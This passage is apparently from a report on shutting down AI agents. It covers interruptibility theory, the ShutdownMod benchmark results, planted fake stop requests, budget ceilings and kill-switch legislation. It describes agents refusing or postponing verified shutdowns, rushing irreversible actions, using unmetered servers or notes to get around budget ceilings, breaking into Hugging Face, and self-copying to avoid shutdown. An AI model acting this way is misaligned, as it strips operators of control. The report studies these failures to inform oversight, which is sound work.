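Soares and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty. An agent can be unsure how to achieve its goal without doubting the goal itself. Suppose programmers build an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, leave it to learn what satisfies them, and plan to tell it they are dissatisfied if it behaves alarmingly. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. Uncertainty helps only if the agent treats a shutdown as evidence that its goal may be wrong, and programmers can make mistakes in building that part too.

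### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error might come to avoid interruptions without planning to. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for each delivery by a short route and 6 by a long one. If staff halt half of its short trips because people are in the way, and a halted trip earns nothing, the short route averages 5 points, which is less than the long route earns.

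The robot's learning method determines what it learns from being stopped. An on-policy method estimates the value of the robot's actual behaviour, including the interruptions, so the robot will come to prefer the long route, where nobody stops it. An off-policy method estimates what the best behaviour would earn, even when the robot did something else. It therefore keeps valuing the short route at 10 points, the reward for an uninterrupted trip.

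Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). According to a summary by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, off-policy methods can learn the best behaviour for a given reward as if nobody had interfered, as long as interruptions stay within certain limits. Without such limits, learning can fail. If staff stopped a robot every time it took a short route, for instance, it could never learn what that route is worth.

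The result covers only what interruptions teach the agent. A robot that values the short route at 10 points would still earn more if it disabled its off switch, and a capable agent might work that out without ever being interrupted. The result also doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the switch working.

A similar bias could arise when a company trains agents under a budget ceiling. If every run that hits the ceiling scores zero, training favours whatever keeps runs below it. Agents could learn to work efficiently, but they could also learn to move work to places the meter doesn't cover. Developers should therefore check how high-scoring agents kept their spending down.

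### How current models respond to a stop request

Earlier experiments found that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, though critics dispute how far those findings apply elsewhere. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) provides broader evidence from seven models. It turns a recorded agent session into a shutdown test by cutting the recording off at some point, inserting a request to stop, and observing how the model responds.

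The recordings came from three collections with 50 tasks or sessions each. SWE-bench Verified contains faults in real software for an agent to repair, Terminal-Bench 2 contains jobs that an agent does by typing commands, and SWE-chat contains developers' real conversations with coding agents. Biyani and colleagues used six requests:

- a plain instruction to stop
- an emergency halt from a human overseer
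- a production incident that needs the agent's computing resources
- a scheduled shutdown
- notice that the requesting team has cancelled the task
- a warning that the agent has used 95% of its token budget, with an order to stop

With ten insertion points for each combination, this came to 63,000 tests.

An agent can't always tell whether a shutdown request comes from its operator or from an attacker, so the instructions in these tests identified a trusted operator by a digital key. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask a control program to check the request's signature.

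The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. These rates are low for a single agent, but the chance that at least one agent fails to comply rises with the number of agents. If an operator asks 100 agents to stop, and each has an independent 1.4% chance of carrying on, there is a 76% chance that at least one will.

In a smaller set of tests, the models had no way to check the request. Biyani and colleagues also planted 32 fake stop requests per model in files and search results that the agent read. The correct response was to ignore them. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench.

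| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check available | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

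Without a signature check, a model that reliably obeys stop requests may also obey fake ones. Gemini nearly always stopped when asked, but it also obeyed most of the fake requests, so anyone who could get text into its input could halt it. Fable 5 ignored almost all the fakes, but also almost a quarter of the genuine requests. When it could check signatures, it complied every time on Terminal-Bench. An operator who relies on stop messages should therefore give the agent a way to verify them.

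Verification doesn't guarantee compliance. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the control program had confirmed the signature. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had completed its fix but not yet submitted it.

Biyani and colleagues used another model to sort the reasons agents gave for carrying on. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request seemed suspicious (39%), although few of these agents used the signature check. On SWE-chat, the most common was that the task came first (26%). On SWE-bench, just over half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason. A stated reason may not be the real cause of the behaviour, and the same is true of the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read.

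Models may also behave better when they can tell that they are in a test. Two other models rated how much each transcript looked like a test, on a scale from 0 to 1. The SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench transcripts scored about 0.95 and 0.98. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably a better guide to ordinary work, at least in software, the field that all three collections come from.

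The study measures only how agents respond to a request once it arrives. An agent that talked its operator out of sending one would count as fully compliant. The agents' goals also came from their instructions, so the tests can't show how a model would behave if it had picked up harmful goals in training.

A model may also decide to stop without actually stopping. *Human Control* (2023), a mathematical treatment of the shutdown problem, distinguishes the agent's decision to obey from the actual shutdown of the agent and its sub-agents. In the ShutdownMod tests, a model passed if it answered that it would terminate, and nobody checked whether a running process had ended.

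Sometimes the person who needs to stop an agent doesn't control it, like the owner of a website that someone else's agent is attacking. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a set of tests for this situation. The tests place text on a web page to make a malicious agent halt when it reads the page. Success depends heavily on the model and partly on chance. Every text tested also stopped harmless agents, so a website that used one would turn away legitimate visitors' agents too.

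Results outside the tests would probably be worse, because Lee and colleagues made sure the agent saw the text in every test it didn't refuse outright. A real agent might never open the page, or its program might cut the text out. The owner would do better to block the agent's access to the site, because a block doesn't depend on how the agent responds to a message.

### Whether a ceiling depends on the agent's cooperation

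A budget ceiling outside the agent doesn't depend on the agent's agreement. If the gateway refuses a model call, the call fails, whatever the agent's goals are. Thornley describes a similar case in MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and can't prevent it, so whether it stops depends only on them. A modern agent may well know about its ceiling, but if it can't reach the gateway or the provider's keys, it is in much the same position for model calls.

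The off-switch game shows why it is better not to count on an agent's cooperation with a budget ceiling. The robot in the game defers because it can learn something about its action from the person's decision. It could not learn this from a simple ceiling, which takes effect at a set number whether the agent's next action is good or bad. If a stop of this kind blocked half of all actions at random, waiting for it would yield 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the example, compared with 1 for acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about lightning, which can also switch a robot off but does so regardless of what the robot was going to do.

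Reaching a well-chosen ceiling is some evidence that a run has gone wrong. In the earlier example of an agent that makes 1,000 runs a month, the $20 ceiling stopped three good runs and five runaways, so a run that reached it was more likely than not to be a runaway. An agent that knew these figures and cared about its user's interests would have some reason to accept the stop, unless it was sure that its own run was one of the three good ones.

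The ceiling limits only the resources it meters. The OpenAI model that paid a fee from a stranger's wallet and the agent that asked a public chatbot for help both found resources that a ceiling on their own model calls would not have counted, though neither is known to have been avoiding a ceiling. An agent with access to a rented server could run a small model there and keep working without the gateway. It could also leave notes for its next run, which starts with a fresh budget. A daily limit would cap the total spending across those runs, but only network restrictions or limits on the cloud account would restrict the agent's use of the server.

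A limit that the agent knows about may also change how it plans. Messages about the remaining budget may encourage an agent to use less of it, but some agents in the ShutdownMod tests hurried instead. In one response to the budget warning, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

When the models couldn't verify requests, the budget warning led to more non-compliance than any other request, at 21% on SWE-bench and 31% on Terminal-Bench. The rates for the human overseer's halt were 1% and 3%. Perhaps the agents took the warning's 95% figure to mean that they could still use the other 5%. The warning was only a message, so these results don't show how agents behave under a ceiling that refuses their calls. But they suggest that an operator shouldn't use a budget warning to stop an agent in an emergency.

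Hurrying is a particular problem if the agent can do something irreversible. An agent that repairs software might skip the final tests and install its fix before its budget runs out. To prevent this, the operator can revoke the agent's installation permission before it learns that its budget is nearly gone.

### A first layer or false reassurance

There is a good case for making ceilings the first layer of protection, because they work the same way for a model that complies with every request and for one that ignores half of them. An operator can test them hundreds of times, as described above, whereas a model's good behaviour in tests may not continue in real use. Many systems also lack even basic means of stopping them. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, analysed some 1,400 incidents of harm from AI. In most cases where there was a chance to stop an agent but it wasn't stopped, the technical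 means to stop it were missing. This is only a rough finding, because language models classified the incidents.

A ceiling also limits how many times an agent can try to get around other safeguards. Suppose each attempt costs 50 cents in model calls and has a 1% chance of success. A $20 budget allows 40 attempts, which gives the agent a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the budget to $2 allows only four attempts and lowers that chance to 4%. These figures assume the attempts are independent and the agent doesn't get better with practice.

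But the first attempt might succeed, and it costs only 50 cents. After that, the agent may no longer need the metered calls. Perez warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere, and that a system may get around attempts to halt it. If a company gives its agents wider permissions because they have a spending limit, the company may end up less safe than before.

Soares and colleagues object more generally to relying on barriers. They think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a more intelligent system may find a way around limits that their designers thought were solid. They would rather remove the incentive to resist. They admit that nobody knew how to do that in 2015, and the ShutdownMod results show that training hasn't fully achieved it since. Operators who need to run an agent today can't wait for a solution,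 so it makes sense to use a ceiling and also choose a model that reliably complies with verified requests.

An agent that has stopped at its budget ceiling 1,000 times may have stopped only because it had no way to continue, so that record can't show whether it would cooperate. The refused calls and blocked connections in the log are more informative. A few retries after a refusal are normal, but an agent that starts looking for another key or another model is working around the stop. The operator should treat that as an incident even if every attempt failed, and find out why it happened before giving the agent any new permissions.

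## Who may order a shutdown, and what the law requires

The right to order a shutdown has to come from a source such as an employer, a contract or a law, and the person who has it may not be able to carry out the shutdown. For example, a night-shift technician may have the password that cuts all of a company's agents off from their model, but no permission to interrupt customer service. If an agent starts paying wrong refunds at three in the morning, the technician isn't entitled to stop it, and the head of customer service, who is, doesn't have the password.

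Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that the term "kill switch" makes shutdown look like an engineering problem. Lawmakers also have to decide who may stop what, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. The red button beside an escalator is the easy case, because the danger is visible and anyone may press it, but even then people may not do so. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught at the bottom of an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later.

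The company that runs an AI agent, the model provider and the owner of a system the agent has entered can each stop part of its activity. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could defend its own servers without anyone's permission. But it couldn't ask anyone to shut the agents down, because it didn't know whose they were.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. According to an Axios report that Perez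 cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A narrow order will cause a broader shutdown than it requires if the operator lacks the controls to apply it narrowly.

The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the model's safeguards. It disclosed no specific national security finding and has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

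The company then trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated method. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. In Perez's view, current rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of staged return, with evidence required before reopening.

The same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest, at the government's request and on the basis of voluntary agreements. An executive order from early June recognises the risks of advanced AI and agents, but it doesn't establish who may order a company to halt a deployed model. The government therefore got what it wanted in both cases without a law written for the purpose, and the companies had no published standard to hold the government to.

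### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, order a stop. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

The bill covers AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others, for example through a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. A company that runs a refund agent on another company's model would almost certainly have no duties under the bill.

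Read strictly, the revenue test leaves out new models, because they earned nothing the year before. Fable 5, for example, was three days old when the government acted. CISA could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do every year.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, CISA would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to maintain the ability to:

- stop the model from producing output
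- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

When writing the rules, CISA would also have to consider milder measures for a credible risk that falls short of an emergency. These include slowing the model's output, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving services to a backup or an earlier version.

An emergency order requires a "covered incident" that has already happened outside testing. The bill lists four kinds:

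- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended behaviour by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment, by the system, of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend

The last of these is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of repairing the code could be said to pursue an unintended goal. The bill's main protection against overreaction is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

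Anadolu Agency reports that the company would carry out the order itself, because the government would have no access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA would then verify this by audit, inspection or other means, an outside check that many shutdown mechanisms lack.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and if the Secretary didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill has no rule for when an order expires or what the company must show before it restarts the model.

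A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue from its models takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the higher fine and keep most of its revenue. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which is probably the stronger threat.

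The bill might not have applied to either of the summer's main events. The known reason for the June directive was a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which isn't one of the bill's four kinds of incident. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover such a case. The bill exempts red-teaming, a form of testing in which people try to make a system misbehave, but its definition requires a controlled environment. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out. However, the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

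On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If Congress doesn't, the bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, but let the developer decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the proposal because another study could cause further delay.

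The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask NIST, the US standards agency, to develop ways to discover and control AI agents, including guidelines for tracking them and verifying who built them. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the bill on 9 September. A week later they had not formally introduced it, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Perez found in early October that Congress had not enacted any system for stopping AI.

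WLRN also describes the Frontier Act, which two representatives from different parties introduced in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power could cover unreleased models, which the AI Kill Switch Act probably doesn't. As introduced, the Frontier Act would also bar states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers. One of its sponsors proposed in November letting states keep stricter rules.

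### The stop button in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The words "safe state" matter because switching something off isn't always safe. If an AI system controls the pumps of a waterworks, for example, turning them off could leave a town without water, so the safe state may be to keep them running at a fixed speed until a person takes over. The developer has to work out the safe state for each system, because the article doesn't list any.

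Whether Article 14 applies depends on what a system does, such as sorting job applications, not on its computing cost. It does not cover many ordinary agents, including most that write software. It gives the people who oversee a system the ability to stop it, whereas the American bill gives a government official the power to order a stop. Perez criticises rules of this kind for leaving open when people may stop a system, how to deal with one that resists, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

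The article doesn't apply yet. According to National Law Review, a law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### California's proposal

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. In September 2026, he ordered a review of the same idea (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, which he released on 18 November, go further than SB 1047's shutdown duty because they would also let the state order a shutdown.

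Under the California proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate and update its safety guidance. The proposal would fill two gaps in the federal bill by letting officials act before an incident and by defining when an order ends.

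The developer would be the first party responsible for containing a problem, and the state would step in only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't. Developers would have to work with their cloud providers to prepare shutdown procedures that cover training runs and agents as well as public access. Independent organisations would regularly test these procedures, including whether a model can resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers, according to Al Bayan's Arabic-language report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

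None of this is binding. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that legislators could propose new bills from 7 December, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra wants to put "real shutdown authority into law".

| Measure | Who could order a stop | When | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident outside testing | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 |
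| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | When the developer decides to | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody new, as it provides guidelines | Not applicable | Announced, but not introduced by 16 September 2026 |
| Frontier Act | The Secretary of Commerce | When development poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced, with changes proposed in November 2026 |
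| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing a high-risk system | Not specified in detail | Law, but applies only from December 2027 |
| California's recommendations | State officials | On compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or loss of control | Not binding, awaiting legislation |

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None of the forty fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, and when the system may run again.

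He then used the roughly 1,400 incidents mentioned earlier to examine what happens in practice. Two language models from different laboratories classified the incidents independently, under rules he had set in advance. The models classified about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, or roughly 970, as having no stop.

That figure doesn't mean that attempts to stop AI fail four times out of five, because a stop that works early enough prevents the harm and so rarely produces an incident report. Reports may also leave out a stop that did happen. Using two models from different companies is better than using one, but both have probably learned from much of the same text and may misread an unclear report in the same way. Setting the rules in advance keeps a researcher from adjusting them to suit the result, but it doesn't correct errors that both models make.

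The models also judged whether someone could have stopped the system and, if so, what was missing. Cases of false information, and of economic and social harm, mostly lacked the legal authority to stop the system or an institution to use that authority. Cases of physical harm, like those involving agents, mostly lacked the technical means. These judgements are less certain than the count of stops because they concern events that never took place. If they are broadly right, a new government power would do little about most agents until their operators build a working stop.

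### The dispute over mandatory kill switches

Supporters want a guaranteed last resort. According to Anadolu Agency, Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down a model that has escaped control. A company might refuse to shut down its model because it would lose revenue or because it disagrees that there is an emergency. Without a law, the government has to rely on persuasion or use a power meant for something else, as it arguably did in June.

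Critics object that a shutdown comes too late. In UA.News' *California Governor Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*, Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy compared Newsom's September order with SB 1047, which required safeguards before training began. Supporters of the federal bill can answer that three of its four triggers don't require harm. A model that hides its actions from a monitor would meet one of them.

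The delay is still long because a company would have 15 days to report an incident, and the Secretary would have to consult two other officials before ordering anything. If the government depends on that report, detection alone could take two weeks in the earlier exposure formula. OpenAI claims its own Control Room can carry out a stop in at most 35 seconds. California's panel would shorten the reporting deadline for critical incidents to 48 hours. Even so, a government order makes sense mainly against a company that won't stop a continuing danger, and the operator has to handle anything faster.

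A second objection is that an order can't reach copies of the model on other computers. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that a model might copy itself across the internet to avoid being switched off. The more ordinary case is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Rep. Ted Lieu concedes in an article on his office's website that his bill doesn't cover these models, because their developers can't repair copies that other people already have. California's report also acknowledges that models on independent servers are hard to disable.

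Perez proposes allowing emergency orders to infrastructure providers and requiring a working stop at each place where someone can halt an agent. A cloud provider could then switch off a copy even if its developer couldn't. But the provider would first have to know which customer is running the copy, and the order wouldn't reach a privately owned computer or, in many cases, a foreign one. These limits would make the power incomplete, but they aren't a good reason to leave hosted models without a stop, since the developer can reach those.

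The third objection concerns the businesses and public services that depend on a model. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) points to the risk for companies that need continuous service. In June, for example, an order about foreign users took the models away from every customer.

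Supporters reply that both proposals allow for less than a full shutdown. The federal bill would have CISA consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems, and California's panel treats a full shutdown as the last resort. These provisions help only customers who have something to switch to. A hospital that has never tried its backup model, or has no staff who can do the work by hand, will lose the service anyway.

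Separating the duty to be able to stop a system from the government's power to order a shutdown makes the dispute easier to judge. The duty is easier to defend because being able to stop a system helps whoever makes the decision, and the June case shows that a company without finer controls has to cut off everyone. The power needs more limits than the federal bill contains, especially a narrower definition of loss of control and a rule for when an order ends. But Anthropic received an order in June even without such a law, and the lack of one left the company with no stated grounds to challenge and no set procedure for getting its model back.

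### Whether any of these rules require a ceiling

None of the measures in the table would require a limit on an agent's spending or steps. The closest provision in the US House of Representatives bill covers slowing a model's output or reducing its computing power. CISA would only have to consider this option, which would apply to a developer's whole system in response to a risk. It wouldn't limit what one customer's agent can spend in one run.

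California's panel also wants the power to cap the use of AI to design its successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The cap might be a limit on computing power, but it would apply to AI research, not to ordinary agents. Financial law is stricter, since Rule 15c3-5 already requires brokers to have automatic limits.

A ceiling alone wouldn't satisfy Article 14 either, because the article requires that a person be able to interrupt the system at any point, and a ceiling takes effect only when the agent reaches the set limit. An operator could use the same gateway for both the ceiling and the interruption by letting an authorised person lower an agent's ceiling to zero. This would block further model calls, but the operator would still have to deal with scripts and payments already under way to bring the system to a safe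 state.
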